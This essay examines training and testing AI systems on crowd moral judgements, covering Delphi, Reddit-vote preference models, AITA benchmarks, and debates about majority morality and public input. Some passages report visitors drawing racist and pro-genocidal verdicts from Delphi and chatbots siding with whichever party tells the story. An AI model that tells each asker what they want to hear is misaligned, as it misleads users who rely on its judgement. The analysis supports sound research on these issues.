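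Delphi's largest source was a dataset called Social Chemistry 101. It contains 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums (AITA and one for confessions), the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, each combining a judgement, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". For situations from AITA, Delphi therefore learned from this dataset what crowdworkers thought rather than how the forum voted.

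Scruples, the dataset of AITA stories, does keep the forum's verdicts. But the Norm Bank took only about 28,000 examples from it, each comparing how acceptable two situations are, and Jiang and colleagues treated these comparisons as a side feature. A third dataset, ETHICS, has a section on everyday morality with long scenarios from Reddit and short ones written by crowdworkers. Delphi trained only on the short ones, about 21,000 examples. ETHICS leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing by design, so a model couldn't learn much about disagreement from these examples.

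The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. Jiang and colleagues turned the Social Chemistry rules into about 1.45 million examples, or 87% of the total. They presented each action alone, as a question and with its situation. They also reversed rules, so that "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". Each rule appears about five times on average, so one crowdworker's unusual opinion would typically be repeated about five times too.

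The table shows how often Delphi chose the same label as the crowdworkers on examples it hadn't trained on.

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, up to the individual, or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

Delphi did worst at separating good acts from those that are up to the individual. Jiang and colleagues point out that this boundary is often unclear, since eating apples is healthy but hardly morally good. The distinction still matters for a chatbot, because telling someone they may share their phone password is different from telling them they should.

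Delphi's usually quoted accuracy, 92.8%, comes from a test of its written answers. Crowdworkers accepted 91.2% of its verdicts on situations and 94.3% of its replies to moral statements, which average to 92.8%. Crowdworkers had also supplied the training data, so the figure mostly measures how well Delphi predicted the judgments of people like those it learned from.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added newer models to the comparison in the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. GPT-3, a much weaker model, had scored 82.8% with 30 examples, which suggests that GPT-4 lost some points because it had no examples of how the Norm Bank uses its labels. Delphi learned most of this usage from few examples. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training data, roughly 1,400 examples, and the remaining 99.9%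 added about six points.

The researchers also wrote 259 situations by hand to test whether Delphi could adjust to context. Delphi classed mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It got 88.7% of the situations right, 13.3 points more than GPT-3 did when given three examples. The researchers report a gap of 16.1 points, which uses GPT-3's weaker result, with 30 examples.

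### How Delphi failed

Members of the public found Delphi's weaknesses within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The Allen Institute added a disclaimer, then required visitors to accept terms before asking anything. Its researchers also updated the software to block racist and sexist judgements.

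Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. Running one might be acceptable in an emergency, so a rule that illegal acts are always wrong wouldn't have solved the problem.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, where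 homeless people, for example, often lack property.

The researchers then collected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked the public version, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if necessary. An improved model, Delphi+, also trained on these answers. It disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements about rights, and its accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed. The crowdworkers still supplied the judgements, but the researchers decided which mistakes most needed correcting, which was partly a moral decision.

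The journal version adds a hybrid system that combines Delphi's predictions with written rules. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. The hybrid system breaks the phrase into parts and rewords it, and Delphi rates each version separately, marking "mass genocide" as negative and "achieve a greater good" as positive. The system then adds judgements based on moral rules such as "do not kill", identifies pairs of judgements that contradict each other, and selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions, which in this case is negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on extreme questions from the public and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

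The journal version is also more explicit about whose morality Delphi learned. Jiang and colleagues say it predicts the judgements of American participants, who were mainly educated and white. Delphi misjudged norms elsewhere, for example by considering it normal to eat with the left hand in India. Jiang and colleagues say it is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. Some critics object to turning a description of people's opinions into a verdict at all.

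Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Delphi ranked care and fairness highest among the moral foundations and loyalty lowest, and on another questionnaire it put individual autonomy ahead of community and religion. This resembles the views of young, liberal Americans, who are overrepresented among crowdworkers. However, the questionnaires didn't transfer easily to a model. In one part, Delphi agreed with every statement and disagreed with nearly every direct negation. Fraser and colleagues therefore had to distinguish between the foundations by how consistently Delphi rejected milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history". Delphi's training on reversed rules may have taught it to react to the form of a sentence.

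Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. Developers of current chatbots usually fine-tune a general language model on ratings of its answers by people or other models. Some also publish the principles they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. When a user asks about reading a partner's messages, such a chatbot will typically discuss trust, safety and what to do next instead of replying "it's wrong". But moral judgements still enter these systems through the ratings, the principles and the forum posts in most models' initial training data.

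### Training on votes

Ratings are expensive, whereas forums already contain millions of answers that readers have voted on. A preference model learns from such votes to give each answer a score, r. It turns the scores of two answers into the probability that people prefer A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is about 73%. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability whenever A was the preferred answer. The developer can then use the scores to train a chatbot to write answers that people would prefer.

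In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on large numbers of comparisons based on votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They called this stage preference model pre-training. They then trained the model on a smaller set of comparisons made specifically for training. The first stage reduced how many of these more expensive comparisons the model needed.

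For Stack Exchange, the researchers scored each answer by rounding log₂(1 + upvotes) to a whole number and adding 1 if the questioner accepted the answer. An accepted answer with three upvotes therefore scores 3, the same as an unaccepted answer with seven. The logarithm stops very popular answers from dominating, because going from 7 to 15 upvotes raises the score as much as going from 511 to 1,023.

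Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with a 2022 paper on the difficulty of datasets. The dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, which include r/ChangeMyView and forums on cooking, law and philosophy, but not AITA. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score.

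Early comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 5% upvote it, while 300 people see a later one and 10% upvote it. The early comment wins by 50 votes to 30, although readers were twice as likely to upvote the later one. A model trained on raw scores would learn the wrong preference from this pair. The rule about posting times removes the pair but doesn't correct the order of the two comments. It also removes pairs in which the early comment was better. And a late comment can still win for reasons other than being better, such as a random upvote soon after it was posted.

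Even when timing is controlled for, an upvote can mean that a reader agreed, laughed, learned something or felt sorry for the writer. On r/ChangeMyView, for example, readers may upvote an objection they like without disagreeing with the post. If the phone developer trained a chatbot on votes from a relationship forum, it might learn that readers enjoy "dump him" more than careful advice. The data would not show whether following the advice left the person who asked better off.

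Readers of different forums also reward different things. In *ComPO* (2025), Sachin Kumar and colleagues trained language models on Reddit preferences and included the name of the subreddit each question came from. This helped the models produce answers that suited the community, whereas random subreddit names made the results worse. For moral questions, the method would make it clearer whose approval a model is predicting, but it would also make it easy to build a chatbot that tells each forum's members what they already think.

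### Testing chatbots on forum dilemmas

Researchers can also compare a general model's answers with people's without training it further. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from AITA and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. They kept the individual judgements instead of only the winning verdict, so they could test whether models reproduce disagreement.

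They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements. The measure of alignment was

Δ = |share of people who find the act acceptable − share of model answers that do|

If 60% of commenters find a phone search acceptable and a model rates it as acceptable 90% of the time, Δ is 0.30. GPT models had the best average Δ of any family, at 0.25, and Claude models averaged 0.28. A panel in which all ten models took turns answering did slightly better, at 0.22.

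The models' judgements were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, Δ rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. The GPT models often gave the same answer every time, usually "acceptable". Chance explains only part of this gap. With 32 judgements on each side, a model with exactly a 50% chance of approving would still differ from an evenly divided public by about 0.10 on average. Telling the models to answer as AITA members of various ages and genders didn't help.

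Russo and colleagues then used a language model to extract 3,783 expressions of value from people's and models' explanations, and grouped these into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, but they made up a much larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

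Part of this difference could come from style, since chatbots tend to name their values directly, while a commenter may just write "your poor kid". But the comparison still gives the phone developer reason for concern, because a chatbot that treats most conflicts as matters of autonomy may defend the boyfriend's right to his messages and say little about honesty or the children.

To widen the range, the researchers developed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each subject, such as family or work, they calculate how often people mention each value. They then use a Dirichlet distribution to draw a random profile that resembles those frequencies, and tell the model to reason from it. Each profile gives every value a share, and the shares add up to 100%. One profile for a relationship dilemma might emphasise honesty and another privacy, so repeated answers vary more, as people's do.

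Russo and colleagues report that this improved alignment by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. If the first figure refers to Δ, a gap of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.09. But a user normally asks a question once, so with a random profile, one woman might be told she was wrong to read the messages while another with the same story is told she wasn't. A single reply that explains how and why people disagree would be fairer to both.

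The dataset has weaknesses too. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, had a language model rewrite them, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from AITA. These may be unusual dilemmas, so the results might not hold for typical posts. According to the paper, NTA and YTA make up 98.6% of the judgements, but it gives their shares as 63% and 27%, which add up to 90%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different total. The researchers also kept only those two verdicts, which excluded commenters who blamed everyone or no one.

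### The same story in different words

Another problem is that people judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, show that this could matter a lot. They reworded 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 without changing the conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B for verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict.

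Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of ordinary inconsistency, since the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when given an identical post again. Retelling the story without AITA's usual language, in either the first or the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Some of the gap Russo and colleagues found may therefore come from their rewriting, although people might also have judged the new versions differently.

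The models also responded to how narrators presented themselves. They blamed a narrator more if the narrator added that friends thought it was an overreaction, or mentioned having behaved this way before. Past behavior is arguably relevant, because a habit is worse than a single lapse. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too.

The instructions made an even bigger difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared prompts that asked for the verdict first, prompts that asked for the explanation first, and a version with no instructions. The two prompts with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three versions agreed in 35.7% of cases. Agreement would be higher for ordinary posts, because the sample contains equal numbers of four verdicts, including the ambiguous cases where no one is at fault. Another model also had to turn the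 uninstructed replies into verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with each other on only 66.1% of such replies. Still, a model's verdict from a single prompt partly reflects that prompt.

Text unrelated to the dilemma can also affect a model's moral judgments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional passages, for example about a bad smell, before moral questions. In one small model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% on average, even in clear cases. The effects on AITA posts were smaller. The largest was in another small model, which became 7.1 percentage points more likely to blame everyone. Compared with a neutral passage, the increase was 4.5 points, so part of the effect came from adding any text. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on AITA posts.

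The phone developer should therefore test a chatbot on several versions of each story, including one told by the other person. If a chatbot tells a woman she was right to look and then tells her boyfriend she had no right to, it has mostly learned to agree with whoever is asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite Myra Cheng and colleagues' finding that models supported both sides in nearly half of AITA cases when given opposing accounts.

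### When the model has already read the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. It is a serious risk here because developers train language models on large amounts of Reddit text, including AITA. If the training data include a thread about a phone search, the model may repeat the majority's verdict from memory. The test would then measure recall, and the model might do much worse on a new conflict from one of the chatbot's users.

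The simplest precaution is to test a model on posts written after its training data end. Russo and colleagues chose posts from after the cut-off for the GPT models, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data. But developers don't always publish exact cut-off dates, and later models may have trained on posts that were new to earlier ones. Later models may also have trained on the Norm Bank's answers, because its creators released it publicly.

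Rewriting posts, as Russo and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to match them with threads in its training data. Their filter is a less convincing safeguard against memorisation, because a model can fail to recognise a story as coming from AITA and still have learned from the original thread how people judged it. The filter also relied on GPT-4o-mini alone, although the study tested ten models.

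A researcher can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on posts from before and after its training cut-off. Suppose a model agrees with the majority on 85% of the earlier posts and 75% of the later ones. The model could have memorized some of the earlier posts, or the later posts could be harder. Testing a second model whose training data include both periods would help to tell the difference. If the second model scores 85% on both sets, the later posts probably aren't harder, and memorization is the more likely explanation.

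Testing a model on new posts doesn't remove every effect of training it on the forum. A model trained on thousands of AITA threads learns that most posters are judged not at fault, which excuses commenters accept and how they phrase a verdict, and it can apply these patterns to new posts. This is fine if the aim is to predict AITA verdicts. But because the model learned from the forum, its agreement with the forum isn't independent evidence that either is right, just as a student who agrees with the only textbook they have read doesn't confirm what the book says.

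## Should an AI system follow the morality it finds online?

Suppose the phone developer solves every measurement problem and learns exactly what people would think about secret phone searches after careful reflection. That alone doesn't settle what the chatbot should say to a woman who has read her boyfriend's messages. An argument from public disapproval to the chatbot's behaviour needs these steps:

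1. Most people judge that secretly reading a partner's messages is wrong.
2. If most people judge an act to be wrong, it is wrong, or at least probably wrong.
3. If an act is wrong, an AI system should discourage it.
4. Therefore, the chatbot should discourage people from secretly reading a partner's messages.

Even perfect measurement cannot establish the first premise until the developer decides whose judgements count. Most Americans might condemn secret searches while most people in another country where the chatbot operates accept them. Jiang and colleagues, who built the moral-verdict model Delphi, write that society has to decide collectively whether such systems should follow universal standards or local beliefs. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed alignment papers and found that researchers rarely gave theoretical reasons for their design choices.

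The third premise concerns the AI system's role rather than the act itself. A pharmacist may think adultery is wrong without lecturing a customer who buys condoms. Similarly, people could condemn secret phone searches and still want a chatbot to give its moral judgement only when a user asks for it. Posts about partners and phones contain many judgements about partners, but hardly any about how a chatbot should behave.

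### Is a majority evidence of what is right?

The second premise is more plausible if moral judgement resembles estimation. In 1907, Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the crowd's combined guess came very close to the true weight. Jiang and colleagues similarly compare moral judgement to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are objective moral truths, averaging many people's judgements might bring us closer to them, though Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether such truths exist.

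Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, consider the comparison with the ox a category error, because a scale can verify the ox's weight but no measurement can settle a moral question.

Even if moral questions have correct answers, a majority is good evidence only under certain conditions. If n people judge independently, n is odd, and each has a probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

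P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 101 people and p = 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With p = 0.45, it is right only about 16% of the time. Adding more people therefore makes a majority less reliable if most of them share a prejudice.

Talat and colleagues cite hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe, as well as past justifications of slavery and twentieth-century homophobia. People who held those views were often as confident in them as people are in their moral views today. People online also don't judge independently, since AITA commenters can read earlier verdicts and X users learn which opinions get likes.

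Public disapproval is better evidence on some subjects than on others. Many adults have had a partner and can imagine both secretly searching a partner's phone and having their own searched, so their disapproval of such searches deserves some weight. A majority's opinion of a group deserves much less weight if few people in the majority have met anyone from that group.

### When a prediction becomes a verdict

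Talat and colleagues argue that perfect accuracy wouldn't make a model like Delphi safe. They first raised their objections in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi's release. Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it represents what people believe. But the answer "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever the creators intended.

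Jiang and colleagues reply that researchers can report moral opinions without promoting them. The World Values Survey has collected people's moral views since 1981, and the social scientists who run it don't endorse the answers by collecting them. On this view, Delphi's verdicts are also reports of common opinion. Claiming that everyone should follow them would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't make.

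The comparison would be stronger if Delphi's answers, like the survey's percentages for a named country, showed whose view they reported and how many people shared it. Delphi's answer was only "it's rude." An answer such as "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude" would meet much of the objection.

A prediction of the majority's moral verdict works as a norm when another program acts on it, even if nobody has argued that the majority is right. Jiang and colleagues mention later projects in which researchers used Delphi to steer AI agents towards social norms in text-based games and to help detect unsafe chatbot conversations. In such a game, Delphi's prediction changes what the agent does.

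Talat and colleagues also object that nobody is accountable for the verdicts. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements had no control over how the model used them, and a user who disagrees has nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part or object. The developer can partly answer this objection by writing down the chatbot's rules, giving reasons for them and responding to complaints.

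Some rules don't require the chatbot to make moral judgements. Talat and colleagues compare them to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. For example, the developer could stop the chatbot from helping anyone install hidden monitoring software, without training it to predict what the public thinks of such software.

### Can conflicting judgements produce a coherent norm?

Researchers who describe public opinion expect to find conflicting judgements, but a person looking for guidance can't follow two judgements that conflict. Talat and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of judgements is a poor basis for a model that tells people what to do.

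The problem can arise even if everyone's views are consistent. Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size, and everyone agrees that a wife may secretly search her lying husband's phone only if two general claims are both true.

| Group | Liars lose their right to private messages | Secret searches are fine if they violate no right to privacy | The wife may search the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
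| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of the public accept each of the two general claims, but two-thirds also reject the conclusion that follows from them. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A model that learned the most common answer to each question would learn all three answers and contradict itself.

Jiang and colleagues call the objection philosophically mistaken. They argue that a finished moral theory has to be consistent but can start from judgements that conflict. Scientists also start from observations that seem to conflict, and philosophers use reflective equilibrium to reconcile conflicting moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as moral theories require.

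This is a good defence of using diverse judgements as raw material, but someone still has to reconcile them. In the example, one could give up either general claim or accept that the wife may search the phone. Each majority is the same size, so the vote counts can't determine which option to choose. The choice needs a reason, such as an argument that even liars keep some right to privacy.

### Why not leave it to the developer?

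If the developer ignores public opinion, the chatbot will reflect someone else's values, probably the developer's. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't give a person special authority on when couples may read each other's messages. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave.

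In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives a practical reason to align AI with shared moral beliefs, which is that they help communities solve problems that require cooperation and maintain stable relationships. Aligning AI with these beliefs could also limit its use for malicious goals. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether objective moral truths exist, since in practice developers can only align AI with someone's beliefs about value.

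A widely shared norm may also reflect knowledge that a developer lacks. Many couples may have learned through arguments to ask before picking up a partner's phone, even to check the time. A developer who started from a general principle of privacy might never think of this. Still, a norm can survive because it suits powerful people or because few people have questioned it. As Jiang and colleagues note, smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world.

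### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI that people can accept despite their moral disagreements. He argues that developers shouldn't try to find the one true moral theory and build it into AI. Even someone who found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and imposing one doctrine through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

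One proposal uses John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for one part of life, but for different reasons. For example, a religious person might support privacy between partners because marriage requires trust, while a liberal might support it because each person should control their own information.

Overlapping consensus is a more demanding standard than majority approval. A rule that 70% of people impose on the other 30% doesn't meet it if the 30% have good reason to reject the rule. Bridging methods such as the one behind Community Notes come closer to this standard, but someone who upvotes a comment about a boyfriend hasn't accepted a principle for governing AI.

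Gabriel considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that each society accepts, but gives three reasons to look for global principles as well. Some societies may support oppressive practices, differences between decent societies can still cause conflict, and developers may not be able to neatly separate advanced AI by country. He suggests human rights as a candidate because people defend them on the basis of African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

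Human rights leave many questions open. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out only some actions. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so they don't translate directly into rules for a chatbot. For example, a right to privacy might justify a chatbot's refusal to help a government spy on its citizens, but might not settle whether a wife may read her husband's texts after he lies.

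Agreement on the wording of AI principles can hide disagreement about their meaning. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Private companies produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

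*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. Online posts can contribute arguments to that process, but counting posts can't replace it.

### When the dispute is about how to treat a minority

Better sampling doesn't protect a small group from a hostile majority. Suppose Roma people make up 2% of a country's population, and that none of them approve of landlords refusing to rent to Roma tenants, but 60% of everyone else do. A representative survey will find 0.98 × 60% ≈ 59% approval. Post-stratification won't change this result, because it weights Roma people by their share of the population, which is 2%.

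*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises a related concern that combining people's ratings to train a chatbot can favour the majority of raters and hide differences between their perspectives. Bridging, which favours statements supported across opposing groups, may not help either. If raters divide mainly into left and right, and both sides are hostile to Roma people, an anti-Roma statement can score well because both sides support it.

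Gabriel accepts that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where those practices have wide support. He also proposes asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be Roma has a strong reason to reject the landlords' rule. This approach uses people's reasoning about fairness instead of their current opinion of the group.

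Jiang and colleagues also use outside standards, testing Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They acknowledge that the declaration excludes some opinions, such as support for slavery, and say that no system can represent every viewpoint at once. They are right to exclude that view, and would be right even if a survey found that most people supported slavery, so the justification has to come from a moral argument.

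Majorities change their minds, often because a minority objects. Talat and colleagues argue that a society needs this disagreement to develop its moral views. A developer should therefore read posts by the people a rule would affect, even if they are too few to change the measured percentages. Their objections may show what is wrong with the rule.

### People who never agreed to take part

A woman who posts on AITA wants strangers to judge her dispute with her boyfriend. She probably doesn't expect her story, or their replies, to help shape how a chatbot advises other couples. Her boyfriend may not know that she has described his messages online. Anyone can read the thread, but that doesn't show that either of them agreed to this use.

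The crowdworkers who labelled text for Delphi at least knew they were being paid to do it. Even so, Talat and colleagues note that asking people for their opinions could count as research on human participants, which may require oversight by an ethics board.

Some uses need stronger justification than others. Reporting that 31% of verdicts blamed the writer reveals little about any individual. Training a model on complete stories is riskier because the model might reproduce personal details. Removing usernames would help, but an unusual story can still identify a couple to their friends.

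Consent also matters to the claim that a chatbot speaks for the public. An election result has authority partly because voters know what they are deciding. A commenter who writes "dump him" as a joke might answer more carefully if they knew the reply could affect advice to millions of people. Commenters who don't know this haven't agreed to have their opinion about one boyfriend used as a general rule.

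Asking everyone for permission would create another sampling bias, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also make people write less frankly. These problems matter to researchers, but they don't justify treating a forum comment as a vote on AI policy.

### When AI influences the opinions it learns from

AI systems already write some of the text that developers might use as evidence of public morality. They can also influence what people write. Jiang and colleagues cite Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms, according to which people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people avoid it. A chatbot that keeps presenting one view as normal could therefore make that view more common.

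A simple model shows how this might happen. Let pₜ be the share of people who condemn secret phone searches in year t. Suppose a share a of people adopt the chatbot's view each year, and c is the share of conversations in which the chatbot condemns the searches. Then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₜ + ac

Suppose 55% of people condemn the searches at first. A chatbot that always gives the majority's view will condemn them every time, so c = 1. If a is 0.1, condemnation rises to 59.5% after a year and about 73% after five. A developer who then collects new posts will find much stronger support for the chatbot's answer, although no one has offered a new argument.

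If the chatbot instead condemns the searches as often as people do, c = pₜ and the expected share of people who condemn them stays at 55%. This removes the drift but, like Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives different advice to people with the same story. Explaining both views to everyone avoids that, though the order and wording of the arguments can still influence people.

These numbers are invented, and Talat and colleagues' debate with Jiang and colleagues doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign people to receive verdicts, balanced explanations or no moral advice from a chatbot, then privately ask their views some months later. Until then, developers shouldn't treat growing agreement with a widely used chatbot as independent evidence that its answers are right.

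### Asking people how AI should behave

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. The Meaning Alignment Institute did this with 500 Americans in a project funded by OpenAI and described in *OpenAI x DFT*. It recruited them through the research platform Prolific to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation.

Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about the value behind their answer. If someone said the girl should talk to a religious leader, the underlying value might be having wise mentors who know her. The chatbot described the value in a "values card", which the participant could edit.

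Participants also read three AI-generated stories, each about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people agreed and few disagreed, the organisers added a link from the first value to the second. These links form a network called a moral graph. One link runs from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity.

Of the 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, the organisers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. They also report that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking, and that 75% gained substantial respect for people across the political divide.

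The agreement is encouraging, but the method may have made it more likely. A story about someone who "realises" that curiosity works better than discipline presents the change as progress. The organisers could test this by showing other participants the reverse story, in which someone "realises" that discipline works better. Democrats and Republicans can also agree that the girl needs wise mentors while disagreeing about whether she may have an abortion. And because a language model wrote the cards and stories, it may have influenced the values it was meant to record.

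The participants hadn't used a chatbot trained on the graph. The organisers expect satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot, as described in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own. The two organizations then trained a model on the public's answers.

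The results became a constitution, a written list of principles for training the model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's own constitution but had different preferences elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles make democratic oversight easier, because people can understand the rules and suggest changes. A model trained on forum posts has no such list for people to inspect.

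In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a more international exercise. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes in response to the disagreements.

People in such exercises know they are taking part and that the questions concern AI. Organisers know whom they recruited, so they can compare the sample with the population. For estimating a percentage, how well the participants represent the public matters more than their small number, and volunteers from an online panel aren't a random sample.

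Scale matters more for finding unusual situations. Participants can discuss only a few cases in 15 to 20 minutes, so these exercises, like deliberative polls, can miss problems the organisers didn't foresee, such as a shared tablet that displays messages automatically. Polis partly addresses this by letting participants add rules, but participants still start from the organisers' question, so their answers are less spontaneous than online posts.

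Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem of authority either. A representative sample of Americans can't consent on behalf of users in India, and a majority can vote for an unfair rule just as it can upvote one. Companies also still decide which recommendations to adopt. If the phone developer consults the public and then rejects a popular rule, publishing the result and the reason for the rejection would at least let people challenge the decision.
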